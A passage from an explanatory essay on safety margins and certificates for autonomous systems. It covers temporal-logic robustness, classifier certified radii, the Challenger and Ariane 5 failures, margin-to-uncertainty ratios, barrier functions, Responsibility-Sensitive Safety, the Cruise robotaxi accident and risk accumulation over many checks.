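|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 18.000 | 10.0 | 13.000 | −9.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.625 | 7.5 | 8.625 | −6.5 |
| 1.0 | 10.500 | 5.0 | 5.500 | −4.0 |
| 1.5 | 8.625 | 2.5 | 3.625 | −1.5 |
| 2.0 | 8.000 | 0.0 | 3.000 | 1.0 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the fourth column, which is 3. "Eventually" takes the largest in the fifth, which is 1. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness of the whole requirement is 1.

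Tuncali and colleagues interpret robustness as a radius around a run, within which any other run also satisfies the formula. Here, a run whose gap and speed differ from those in the table by less than 1 at every moment would still pass. In their example, a car with adaptive cruise control must keep its distance from the car ahead above zero from time 5 onwards. The robustness is −1.0841, the value at time 5.2446, when the violation is worst. The minimum ignores every other moment, so a run that passes a pedestrian at 0.2 m once scores the same as a run that does so fifty times.

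Engineers mostly use robustness to look for failures in simulation, which is called falsification. A program varies inputs such as throttle and brake to lower the robustness, and stops once it falls below zero. Under a speed limit of 120, runs that peak at 60 and 115 both pass, but their robustness values of 60 and 5 direct the search towards the second. For falsification, the number only has to fall as a run gets closer to failure, but it has to mean more than that when a safety case uses it as evidence.

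### Margins on different scales

The robustness of 1 in the depot example is the smaller of 3 metres and 1 metre per second. If the engineer records speed in km/h, the speed threshold and the robustness of the speed condition both become 3.6. The smaller value is now 3, which comes from the gap instead of the speed. The robustness has tripled, although neither the run nor the requirement has changed.

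Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They consider a car whose speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine's part of the formula can reach thousands while the speed's part stays in the tens, so one can hide the other completely. Counting revolutions per hour would turn 4,000 into 240,000 and widen the gap. Their program works on one part of the requirement at a time instead of combining the two numbers. It chooses between the parts by how much progress each has yielded, as a gambler might choose between slot machines.

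Margins in different units are hard to put on a common scale. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which a run passes if the speed stays below 50 or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point. The speed peaks at 5, so its robustness is 45 out of a possible 50. The engine peaks at 1,000, so its robustness is −1,700. The robustness of an "or" is the larger of the two values, here 45. Dividing 45 by 2,100, the largest value either part could reach, gives 0.02, which makes a comfortable pass look narrow. Dividing it by 50, the largest value the speed part could reach, gives 0.9.

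*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) warns that a robustness value computed from different physical units has no direct physical meaning. It suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating bounds. For the depot vehicle, an engineer might divide distances by a sensor range of 50 m and speeds by the limit of 10 m/s, which turns 3 m and 1 m/s into 0.06 and 0.1. These values no longer depend on the units, but on the choice of 50 m and 10 m/s. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) points out that choosing a suitable scale takes expert knowledge of the system.

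Adding margins can hide a failure even when the units agree. A robot with 5 m to spare in front and −0.5 m at its side has hit something, yet the sum is positive, at 4.5 m. The rule for "and" avoids this by taking the minimum.

Two margins in the same unit aren't always equally reassuring either, since being 3 m from an approaching forklift is more dangerous than being 3 m from a wall. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, object that the usual robustness of a basic condition ignores how the vehicles can move. They generate many future paths for the vehicle, find the share that still meet the condition at each future step, average over the steps, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. Scores for conditions about lanes, distances and speeds then all have the same range. The score is still not the probability of an accident, because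 it depends on which paths the program samples and is no longer a frequency after rescaling.

### The certified radius of a classifier

The vehicle also needs a classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "person" or "plastic bag" to camera images. A classifier's certified radius is a distance from a given input within which the label provably stays the same. For images, this distance is usually measured in pixel brightness. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that would get another label.

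A margin that measures how far an input can move without changing its label is different from the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier with two inputs outputs "person" when its score, 3x + 4y − 10, is positive. At x = 4 and y = 2, the score is 10. The score can change by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance (its Lipschitz bound), so the label stays the same within a radius of 10 / 5 = 2. Multiplying the formula by 100 raises the score to 1,000 and the Lipschitz bound to 500, so the label and the radius don't change.

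The radius depends on how the engineer measures distance. If the limit applies to the change in each input separately, the guaranteed radius is 10 / (3 + 4), or about 1.43. For a large neural network, the exact distance is usually too hard to compute, so certification methods give a smaller, provable radius.

The certificate shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a classifier labels a crouching person as a plastic bag, with a certified radius of 2, it will provably give the same wrong label to every image within that radius.

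### Safety factors and the Challenger O-rings

The vehicle's designers calculated their margin by subtracting, but structural engineers usually divide. A safety factor is the load at which a structure fails divided by the load its designers expect, so it has no unit. The equivalent for the vehicle is 18 / 15 = 1.2. A safety factor only makes sense with a definition of failure, because a beam may bend permanently under one load, crack under a larger one and break under an even larger one.

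Seven astronauts died in January 1986 when the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch. Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal in one of its solid-fuel boosters. After an earlier flight, engineers had found that gas had eroded a ring by one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials concluded that the joint had "a safety factor of three".

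The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, objected to this use of the term "safety factor". Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its intended load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the material. If the intended load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers of the O-rings never intended them to erode. Erosion meant the joint was behaving in a way nobody understood, so nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

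NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but the model was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value. Given that scatter alone, a predicted erosion of one-third of a radius could turn out to be two-thirds, which would cut the supposed factor of three to 1.5. The factor measured how far the gas was from eroding through a ring, but gas had also blown past rings that it had not eroded through, so the joint could fail in another way first.

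Feynman found a similar drift in the main engines. The original rule was to approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. When blades in the fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and by that standard the safety factor had fallen from two to one at best. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that only a completely fractured blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that regular inspection might make this safe, but he questioned how well anyone knew that cracks always grow slowly enough for that to work.

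### The chance that an error exceeds the margin

The vehicle's 3 m margin would be ample if its stopping distance never varied by more than a few centimetres, and inadequate if it often varied by 5 m. Suppose the true stopping distance differs from the calculated 15 m by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The vehicle hits the obstacle if the error exceeds 3 m.

For a vehicle whose error has a standard deviation of 0.6 m, a 3 m margin is five standard deviations, and the error exceeds it about 3 times in 10 million stops. For a vehicle with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the same margin is two standard deviations, and the error exceeds it about once in 44 stops. The second vehicle is roughly 80,000 times as likely to hit the obstacle.

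Small mistakes in estimating the errors also have large effects. If the first vehicle's stopping distance is on average 0.6 m longer than calculated, the margin shrinks to four standard deviations, and the chance rises about 110-fold, to 3 in 100,000. The normal curve is a strong assumption too. For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of exceeding the average by k standard deviations to 1 / (1 + k²), which is 1 in 26 at five standard deviations. An engineer who knows only the average and the standard deviation can therefore claim only that the chance is at most 1 in 26. Claiming anything close to 3 in 10 million requires further evidence about rare errors, such as records of many real stops.

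### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

American nuclear weapons laboratories faced an extreme form of this difficulty because the United States stopped testing its warheads in 1992. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, an audit for Congress, dates their common method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), to 2001.

The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* uses a two-stage warhead as an example to explain the calculation. The first stage must produce enough energy to set off the second. The margin M is the best estimate of the first stage's output, at the low end of its operating range, minus the best estimate of the minimum the second stage needs. The uncertainty U has two parts. U₁ is how far the real output might fall below its estimate, and U₂ is how far the real minimum might lie above its estimate.

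M / U = (estimated output − estimated minimum) / (U₁ + U₂)

If the ratio is above 1, the lowest credible output still exceeds the highest credible minimum.

For the vehicle, the output is the gap and the minimum is the stopping distance. Suppose the sensor may overstate the gap by 0.5 m and the vehicle may need 1.5 m more road than calculated. Then U is 2 m and M / U is 1.5. If the depot fits unfamiliar tyres and the vehicle may now need 4 m more road than calculated, U rises to 4.5 m and M / U falls to 0.67, although the estimated margin is still 3 m.

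The ratio states the uncertainty explicitly, whereas a safety factor leaves it implicit in the engineer's choice of two or three. The laboratories can also track the ratio as a warhead ages, for example by plotting M / U against the age of the gas in its gas bottle to decide when to replace the bottle. Some designs have such small margins that the laboratories have little choice but to reduce U. The designers of the W88 warhead wanted a high yield for its weight, and the National Research Council notes that this left a small margin in the first stage even under the best circumstances.

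Reactor engineers use a related approach called "best estimate plus uncertainty". Pilch and Trucano (2006) also apply the phrase to warheads in *Ideas underlying quantification of margins and uncertainties(QMU)*. For example, a reactor analyst estimates the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident, adds an allowance for errors in the calculation, and compares the total with a limit, which is 1,204 °C in American rules.

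The ratio is also ambiguous. When the National Research Council reviewed the method, the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If all the uncertainty lies in the minimum and is normally distributed, a ratio of 1.5 means a 6.7% chance of failure when U is one standard deviation and 0.13% when U is two. The laboratories tried to make U cover every credible value, but the council doubted that anyone could show it did.

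The council also describes two situations that a single ratio doesn't distinguish. In one, manufacturing varies, and 90% of devices work. In the other, all devices are practically identical, but physicists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 90% chance that every device works and a 10% chance that none does. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first situation and leaves it at 90% in the second. Similarly, in a fleet of depot vehicles, uneven brake pads cause occasional long stops, whereas a wrong figure for the grip of the asphalt affects every vehicle at every stop.

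### The unprotected variable on Ariane 5

An estimate of U includes only the uncertainties somebody thought of. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996 because engineers had assumed a margin without checking it for the new rocket. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software carried over from Ariane 4.

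The software ran in the two units that measured the rocket's movements. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety".

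The margin was real on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large for its format. This shut down the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, the active unit, which ran the same software. The rocket's main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection. The calculation that caused the shutdowns served no purpose after lift-off.

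If the variable grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, any safety factor below five on Ariane 4 would have been too small for Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. The Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and tests. It also told the developers to identify every implicit assumption, in the code and its justification documents, about the values equipment would supply.

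## Why can a certified action still lead to harm?

A certificate is a conditional statement. The vehicle's certificate for braking at 3 m/s² means that if the gap is 18 m, the speed is 10 m/s and the brakes respond as the model predicts, then in a tenth of a second the gap will exceed the stopping distance by about 2.76 m. The arithmetic proves that the conclusion follows from these conditions, but not that the conditions are true.

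### Seven assumptions

Seven things have to be true before the certificate protects anyone at the depot.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the depot | The certificate is then |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint captures the hazard | The vehicle checks the road ahead, and a person walks into its side | irrelevant |
| The vehicle knows its state | The sensor reports a gap of 18 m when the real gap is 14 m | false |
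| The model is right to within the error allowance | Worn brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | false |
| Disturbances stay within their assumed limits | A trailer rolls into the vehicle and pushes it forward | false |
| A permitted action exists at every later step | A lorry close behind rules out hard braking | true for this step only |
| The vehicle carries out the action as certified, and in time | The brake command arrives a full second late | irrelevant |
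| Nothing bypasses the check | A technician steers by a remote control that skips the safety filter | irrelevant |

Harm can follow a certified action because the certificate is false of the real system, meaning that at least one of its claims about that system is untrue. A certificate can also be irrelevant, meaning that its claims are all true but the harm comes from something they don't describe, such as a person at the side of the vehicle or an action that nobody checked.

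Software agents can fail in both ways. The purchasing agent with €500 left to spend and a €380 order has a calculated margin of €120. That margin is wrong if the balance is out of date and another order has already used €200 of the budget. Even a correct margin is irrelevant if the agent orders the wrong chemical or can pay through a second tool that the filter doesn't inspect.

### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

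Suppose the vehicle's real braking is 3.5 m/s², and the software still assumes 5 m/s².

real stopping distance = 5 + 10² / (2 × 3.5) = 5 + 14.3 = 19.3 m

real margin = 18 − 19.3 = −1.3 m

The software reports a margin of 3 m. If the vehicle takes the full half second to react, it has 13 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. If the brakes happened to come on at once, it would stop after 14.3 m, and nobody would notice that the certificate was false.

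An error allowance can fix this. If the designers calculate with 3.5 m/s² from the start, the vehicle may approach an obstacle 18 m away at no more than 9.6 m/s, so the correction lowers the speed limit by only 0.4 m/s. But it is difficult to know that 3.5 m/s² is the right value.

A larger allowance for the brakes doesn't help when the certificate is irrelevant to the harm. Suppose the brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s² and the vehicle stops 3 m short of the obstacle, as certified, but the forklift behind it doesn't stop and hits it. The designers need another constraint, and they will only add one if somebody has thought of the forklift. They have to search for hazards to discover that a certificate is irrelevant, because brake tests can only show that it is false.

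### Filters that cannot see the danger

Some constraints are hard to write as a formula. For example, a robot carrying an open container must not spill the contents, but spilling is difficult to define in terms of camera pixels. Engineers therefore build a latent safety filter, in which a neural network called an encoder is trained to compress the robot's observations into a short list of numbers, and the barrier function is defined on those numbers.

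Compression discards information, so a safe state and an unsafe one can be encoded as the same numbers. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which this makes the safety check fail. The system has two quantities, x and y, but the encoder keeps only x. With illustrative numbers, suppose the state is safe as long as 1 − x − 0.5y is at least zero, x stays at 0, and y doubles every second. If y starts at 0, the true safety value stays at 1. If y starts at 0.1, it passes 2 after about 4.3 s and the system becomes unsafe. A barrier function of 1 − x equals 1 throughout both runs.

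The filter's model predicts x perfectly, so engineers who compare its predictions with the actual values of x find no error. A monitor that receives only the encoder's output and the commands cannot distinguish the two runs either, because both are the same in each run. The impossibility depends on all three of these features of y: the encoder's output never reflects it, it grows on its own, and it can lower the safety value without limit.

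If the hidden quantity decays instead of growing, the designers can still get a guarantee by leaving two margins. One covers the error in the model of the encoder's output. The other, which Mootz and colleagues call the fiber defect, covers the largest drop in true safety between states that the encoder maps to the same output.

They estimated both allowances for a simulated cart that balances a pole and has to stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. They trained 30 plain encoders, and another 30 whose output also had to allow the cart's position to be recovered. They excluded one plain encoder because it let the cart leave the track. For all 29 others, the two allowances together exceeded the barrier function's highest possible value, so the bound certified nothing. For 29 of the 30 encoders trained to preserve the position, the total was below that value.

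Model error, which earlier work measured, would not have identified the better encoders. It averaged 1.29 for the encoders that kept the position and 0.96 for the plain encoders, although the difference could be chance. The median estimate of the fiber defect was 0.032 for the encoders that kept the position and 0.803 for the plain encoders.

All 59 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment compares only their guarantees. The count of 29 out of 30 depends on a tuning constant and falls to 3 when that constant is a quarter as large. Mootz and colleagues estimated the allowances from samples, built no filter, and gave the encoders the cart's true state instead of camera images. These limitations do not affect the impossibility result, which is proved mathematically.

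Another response to imperfect sensing is to bound the perception network's error. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "perception contracts", which the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues developed. The researchers prove that the system is safe if the network's error stays within certain bounds, but their guarantee of whether, and to what degree, a particular network meets those bounds is statistical.

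### A drone that has to turn before it can brake

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, brakes by tilting until its thrust pushes against its motion. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (Shi, Wen and Liu, 2026) examines a barrier function that leaves out the time the quadrotor needs to tilt. The function is the distance to the obstacle minus v² / (2a), where v is the speed and a is the strongest available braking. The simulated quadrotor has a = 22 m/s², so at 5 m/s the function requires only 25 / 44 = 0.57 m between the quadrotor and the obstacle.

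The quadrotor can turn at most 3.05 radians (about 175°) per second. If its thrust points straight at the obstacle, it has to turn through 90° before any thrust slows it down. That turn takes 0.51 s, during which the quadrotor travels 2.6 m at 5 m/s. It needs at least 3.1 m in total to stop, but the barrier function certifies any distance of 0.57 m or more. Between those two distances the certificate is false, because the barrier value is zero or positive even though no command can prevent a collision.

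A constant error allowance is a poor remedy because the missing distance grows with speed and depends on the direction of thrust. Shi and colleagues tested a controller with one large fixed margin. In a scenario with a turning obstacle, the controller had no permitted action from the first step and completed none of its 30 episodes. Making the allowance too large can therefore violate another assumption on the list, that a permitted action exists.

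In simulations with wind, a controller that used the stopping-distance barrier failed in 3 of 20 episodes with an oncoming obstacle and in 5 of 20 with the goal behind the obstacle. Failures include timeouts as well as collisions. The controller completed all 20 episodes with the turning obstacle, where the quadrotor's path stayed out of the uncertified gap. A controller whose barrier function also accounts for the current thrust direction completed every episode in all three scenarios.

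This improved barrier function is very cautious. With 4 m of clearance and the thrust at right angles to the escape direction, it permits only 1.32 m/s, although a simulated escape still worked at 8.26 m/s. It certifies that an escape exists from the present state, but it doesn't guarantee a safe flight. Shi and colleagues don't claim that the controller will always find another permitted action at the next step.

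### Moving a certificate to another model

Engineers often design a barrier function for a simple model, because the full equations of a robot are unwieldy. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, calculate how much to hold back when they move it to a more realistic model. They use a function V that measures how far apart the states of the two models are. Under suitable control, V has to shrink over time. The transferred barrier function is

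new barrier = old barrier − φ(V)

where φ is an allowance that grows with the mismatch V.

The allowance has to cover both the rate at which the filter may use up the barrier and any remaining difference in how the two models move. In the simplest case all the rates are proportional. Let V shrink at a rate of at least p × V, let the filter use up the barrier at a rate of at most q times its value, and let the remaining difference cost at most r × V. Then φ(V) = c × V is large enough if

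c ≥ r / (p − q), with p greater than q

With p = 3, q = 1 and r = 4, c is 2, so a mismatch of 0.5 reduces the barrier by 1. If the mismatch doesn't shrink faster than the filter is allowed to use up the barrier, no allowance of this form works.

The paper's one demonstration is a simulated quadrotor that flies between spherical obstacles without touching them. The barrier function comes from a model of a point that can accelerate in any direction. But Bousias and colleagues match the point's position and velocity to the quadrotor's at every moment, so by their definitions V and φ are always zero, and the flight doesn't test the allowance. A zero allowance also leaves no margin for the time the quadrotor needs to tilt, the omission that Shi and colleagues measured.

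### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a public road, a certificate also depends on assumptions about other drivers. The best-known proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses its five rules of careful driving mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

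RSS's rule against hitting someone from behind sets a minimum following distance. This distance assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as possible, while the rear car speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately.

minimum distance = v_r × t + a × t² / 2 + (v_r + a × t)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula gives the depot vehicle's stopping distance.

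Suppose the depot vehicle follows a van, both at 10 m/s. Let t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 5 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 m.

Once the distance falls below the minimum, RSS allows the rear car its reaction time and then requires it to brake by at least b_r until the distance is sufficient again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front, if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof of this front-to-back case, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

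If the van brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the vehicle needs a gap of 12.35 m. With a gap of 11.1 m, it hits the van even though it has obeyed the rule exactly.

RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident, but such a car can still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to stop a neighbour from hitting it. They prove that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the rules and assumptions. Because RSS makes a claim about responsibility, a safety case whose top claim is about injuries would also need evidence of how often other drivers break the assumptions.

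### Friction, slopes and other people's brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the distance formula can miss collisions that happen while both cars are still braking, because it compares only the places where the cars come to rest. Suppose both cars travel at 10 m/s, the front one can brake at 3 m/s² and the rear one at 6 m/s², and the rear car takes 0.5 s to react without accelerating. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car needs 13.3 m to stop and the front car needs 16.7 m. But the gap shrinks by 0.375 m during the reaction time and by another 0.375 m before the rear car has slowed to the speed of the front one, so the cars collide if they start less than 0.75 m apart.

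The 2017 proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. This example violates that assumption, so it does not disprove the theorem. An engineer who uses the formula without that assumption gets a false certificate. Koopman and colleagues give a longer formula that covers the cases the proof leaves out.

Their other objections are about the numbers that go into the formula. Friction between tyres and road limits braking, and downhill slopes and bends reduce the braking available. If the depot vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² on the flat, it can brake at only about 4 m/s² down a 10% slope with the same surface. Its stopping distance from 10 m/s then rises to 17.5 m, and the 3 m margin falls to 0.5 m. In a bend with a radius of 25 m, the tyres need 4 m/s² of sideways grip at that speed, which leaves √(5² − 4²) = 3 m/s² when braking begins.

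A car can't measure all of this in advance. Braking depends on the road under each tyre during the stop, which can be quite different from the average over a kilometre. Brakes weaken when hot or wet. The car in front may have better tyres or brakes than its maker fitted, and Koopman and colleagues add that even the strength of the driver's leg makes a difference. Sensor noise is a more basic problem. However well the car filters its readings, there is always some chance that a run of bad ones causes a crash, and a proof that assumes the readings are true can't rule this out.

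Assuming the worst everywhere would avoid many of these failures but would make the car useless. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculate minimum following distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how hard each can brake. The longest is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip, and nobody would accept that gap on a dry road.

### Choosing assumptions for each road

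Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that regulators should set the parameters to reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. This answers the objection that one set of numbers can't suit every road, but the car still has to determine the road conditions. They also acknowledged that if the rear car assumes the front car can stop instantly, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary. Under that more cautious assumption, the depot vehicle would need 17.35 m behind the van instead of 11.1 m.

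To handle that, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry road" and "steep, icy road", each with strict limits on the quantities in the formula. Engineers prove that the following distance is safe in the worst case inside each small domain, and they can test that case physically. The car estimates which domain it is in and switches when conditions change. For instance, it might switch to an icy domain before a bridge when the air is near freezing, even if no sensor has detected ice.

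The proof now shows that the car is safe from this type of collision if it has chosen the right domain, so all the uncertainty is in that choice. Koopman and colleagues concede that this may look like only moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that it is an improvement because engineers can treat the choice as a matter of probability without weakening the proofs. That seems right, but a wrong choice can leave the car much too close to the one ahead. In their table, a car that expects to brake at 0.6 to 1.0 times gravity, behind one that can brake at 0.7 to 1.0, needs a gap of 40.5 m. If it can manage only 0.1 to 0.3, it needs 338 m. The paper leaves the mathematics of switching between domains to later work, so it gives no figure for how often a car would choose wrongly.

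Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the paper and employed Weast, so the paper is not an outsider's attack on RSS. It confirms the original formula for common situations, and its goal is to make RSS usable on real roads.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 m), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

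Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. The published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, according to Koopman (2024). The investigation is still useful evidence of technical failure, because its findings reflect badly on the company that paid for it.

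According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It classified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent also found that the taxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

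The choice of constraint matters here too, whether or not the taxi computed anything like a formal certificate. If a filter had checked that the lane was clear and that the taxi could stop before any obstacle ahead, both conditions could have been true, with metres to spare, while the woman lay under the car. The margin would have been irrelevant to the hazard beneath the taxi because it measured only the space around it, and better estimates of the distance to other vehicles would not have changed that.

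Other road users also behaved in ways the software didn't anticipate. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) finds that the taxi could have avoided the first impact in several ways, but its programming couldn't recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. After that collision, the taxi lost track of her. In terms of the list, a person thrown sideways into the lane is a disturbance outside the assumed limits. Blaming the human driver wouldn't settle the matter under RSS, since one of its responsibility rules requires a car to avoid any accident it safely can.

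Two of the assumptions seem to have held. The taxi had a much safer action available after the impact, which was to stay where it was. The published findings attribute the dragging to the decision to pull over, not to the steering or brakes. Pulling over was in effect the taxi's recovery manoeuvre. It may be sensible after a minor side impact, but here it caused the dragging because the taxi had misidentified what happened.

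*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the taxi could have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. If this rule applies only when the software detects that the taxi has hit a pedestrian, it relies on the same perception that failed in San Francisco. A rule to stay still after any detected collision would have covered this crash, because the taxi detected an impact and was wrong only about its type. But that rule would also leave taxis blocking the road after many harmless bumps.

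## Do certified actions add up to a safe run?

The depot vehicle checks an action every tenth of a second, so it makes 10,000 checks in about 17 minutes. If every certificate is true, the induction proof for control barrier functions covers the whole drive, because each permitted action leaves the vehicle in a state from which it can pass the next check. But if each certificate has a small chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false grows with the number of checks.

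### Small chances over many decisions

Suppose the violation probability is 1 in 10,000 per decision and the decisions are independent. The chance of getting through n decisions without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, so over 10,000 decisions

chance of at least one violation = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real decisions are rarely independent. A misaligned sensor can spoil every check for a whole day, for instance. The union bound works regardless of how the decisions depend on each other:

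chance of at least one violation ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here the sum is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1, so the upper bound on the chance of a violation during the run is 100%. The true chance is only 1 in 10,000 if all the violations always occur together, and 100% if no two ever occur in the same run. A designer who knows only that each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation can't rule out either case.

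| Violation probability per decision | 10,000 independent decisions | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 1% |

The usual remedy is to set a limit on the total risk for the run and divide it among the decisions. To keep the total at 1% over 10,000 decisions, each decision can carry a risk of at most 1 in a million. If the vehicle works eight hours a day for 250 days, it makes 72 million decisions, and the same 1% limit allows each one a risk of about 1 in 7 billion.

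Exact certificates have the same problem if they rest on an assumption that is only usually true. The subtraction 18 − 15 = 3 has no violation probability, but the arithmetic above still applies to the vehicle if the sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each check of overstating the gap by more than the error allowance. Worn brakes, by contrast, make the certificates false at every check until someone replaces the brakes. The chance of at least one violation therefore stays close to the chance that the brakes are worn, but there may be hundreds of violations.

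### Two checks that pass and a combination that fails

Errors can also combine within one decision. Suppose the vehicle measures a gap of 18 m and calculates a stopping distance of 15 m. If the sensor may overstate the gap by up to 2 m, the real gap is at least 16 m, and the vehicle can still stop in time. If the sensor is accurate but the vehicle may need up to 2 m more road than calculated, it needs at most 17 m and has 18 m. A designer who checks the two errors separately finds no problem, but if both happen at once, the vehicle could need 17 m and have only 16 m.

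When both errors are distances, the designer can add them and compare the total of 4 m with the 3 m margin. This is harder if one of the errors is a wrong label. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that act on records returned by their tools. In its main example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction. The agent has a record with the source "credit check" and a risk score of 0.46. The policy permits approval up to a score of 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check. If it comes from a sanctions screen, the limit is 0.08 lower, at 0.52.

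The record's label may be out of date, in which case the score came from the sanctions screen. The current score may also be up to 0.10 higher than the recorded one.

| What is wrong | Worst score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | passes |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | passes |
| The label | 0.46 | 0.52 | passes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | fails |

Delattre and colleagues' non-composition theorem states that a certificate for every possible label and another for every possible score can both hold while some combination of label and score is unsafe. The proof generalizes the example. Let q be the looser limit, Δ the shift between the limits and ε the largest drift in the score. The separate checks pass and the joint check fails for every score above q − Δ − ε, up to the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. In the example, these are the scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50. The range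 is as wide as the smaller of Δ and ε, here 0.08, so the problem disappears if both sources have the same limit or the score can't drift.

Their program, CAGE, checks the combinations directly. It lists every version of the record that differs by at most one label (8 to 18 versions in their tests) and applies the worst drift to each. It allows the action only if every version passes, and otherwise refers the decision to a person. In the example, it refuses to approve the transaction. Any gate that guarantees safety under these errors would have to refuse too, because nothing in the record shows which version is true.

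### Certifying the policy or a learned copy

If the policy is a program made of simple comparisons between numbers, a version called CAGE-Exact reads the limits from it and certifies that the policy itself permits the action under every listed error. The certificate therefore concerns the rule the organisation chose, though it doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

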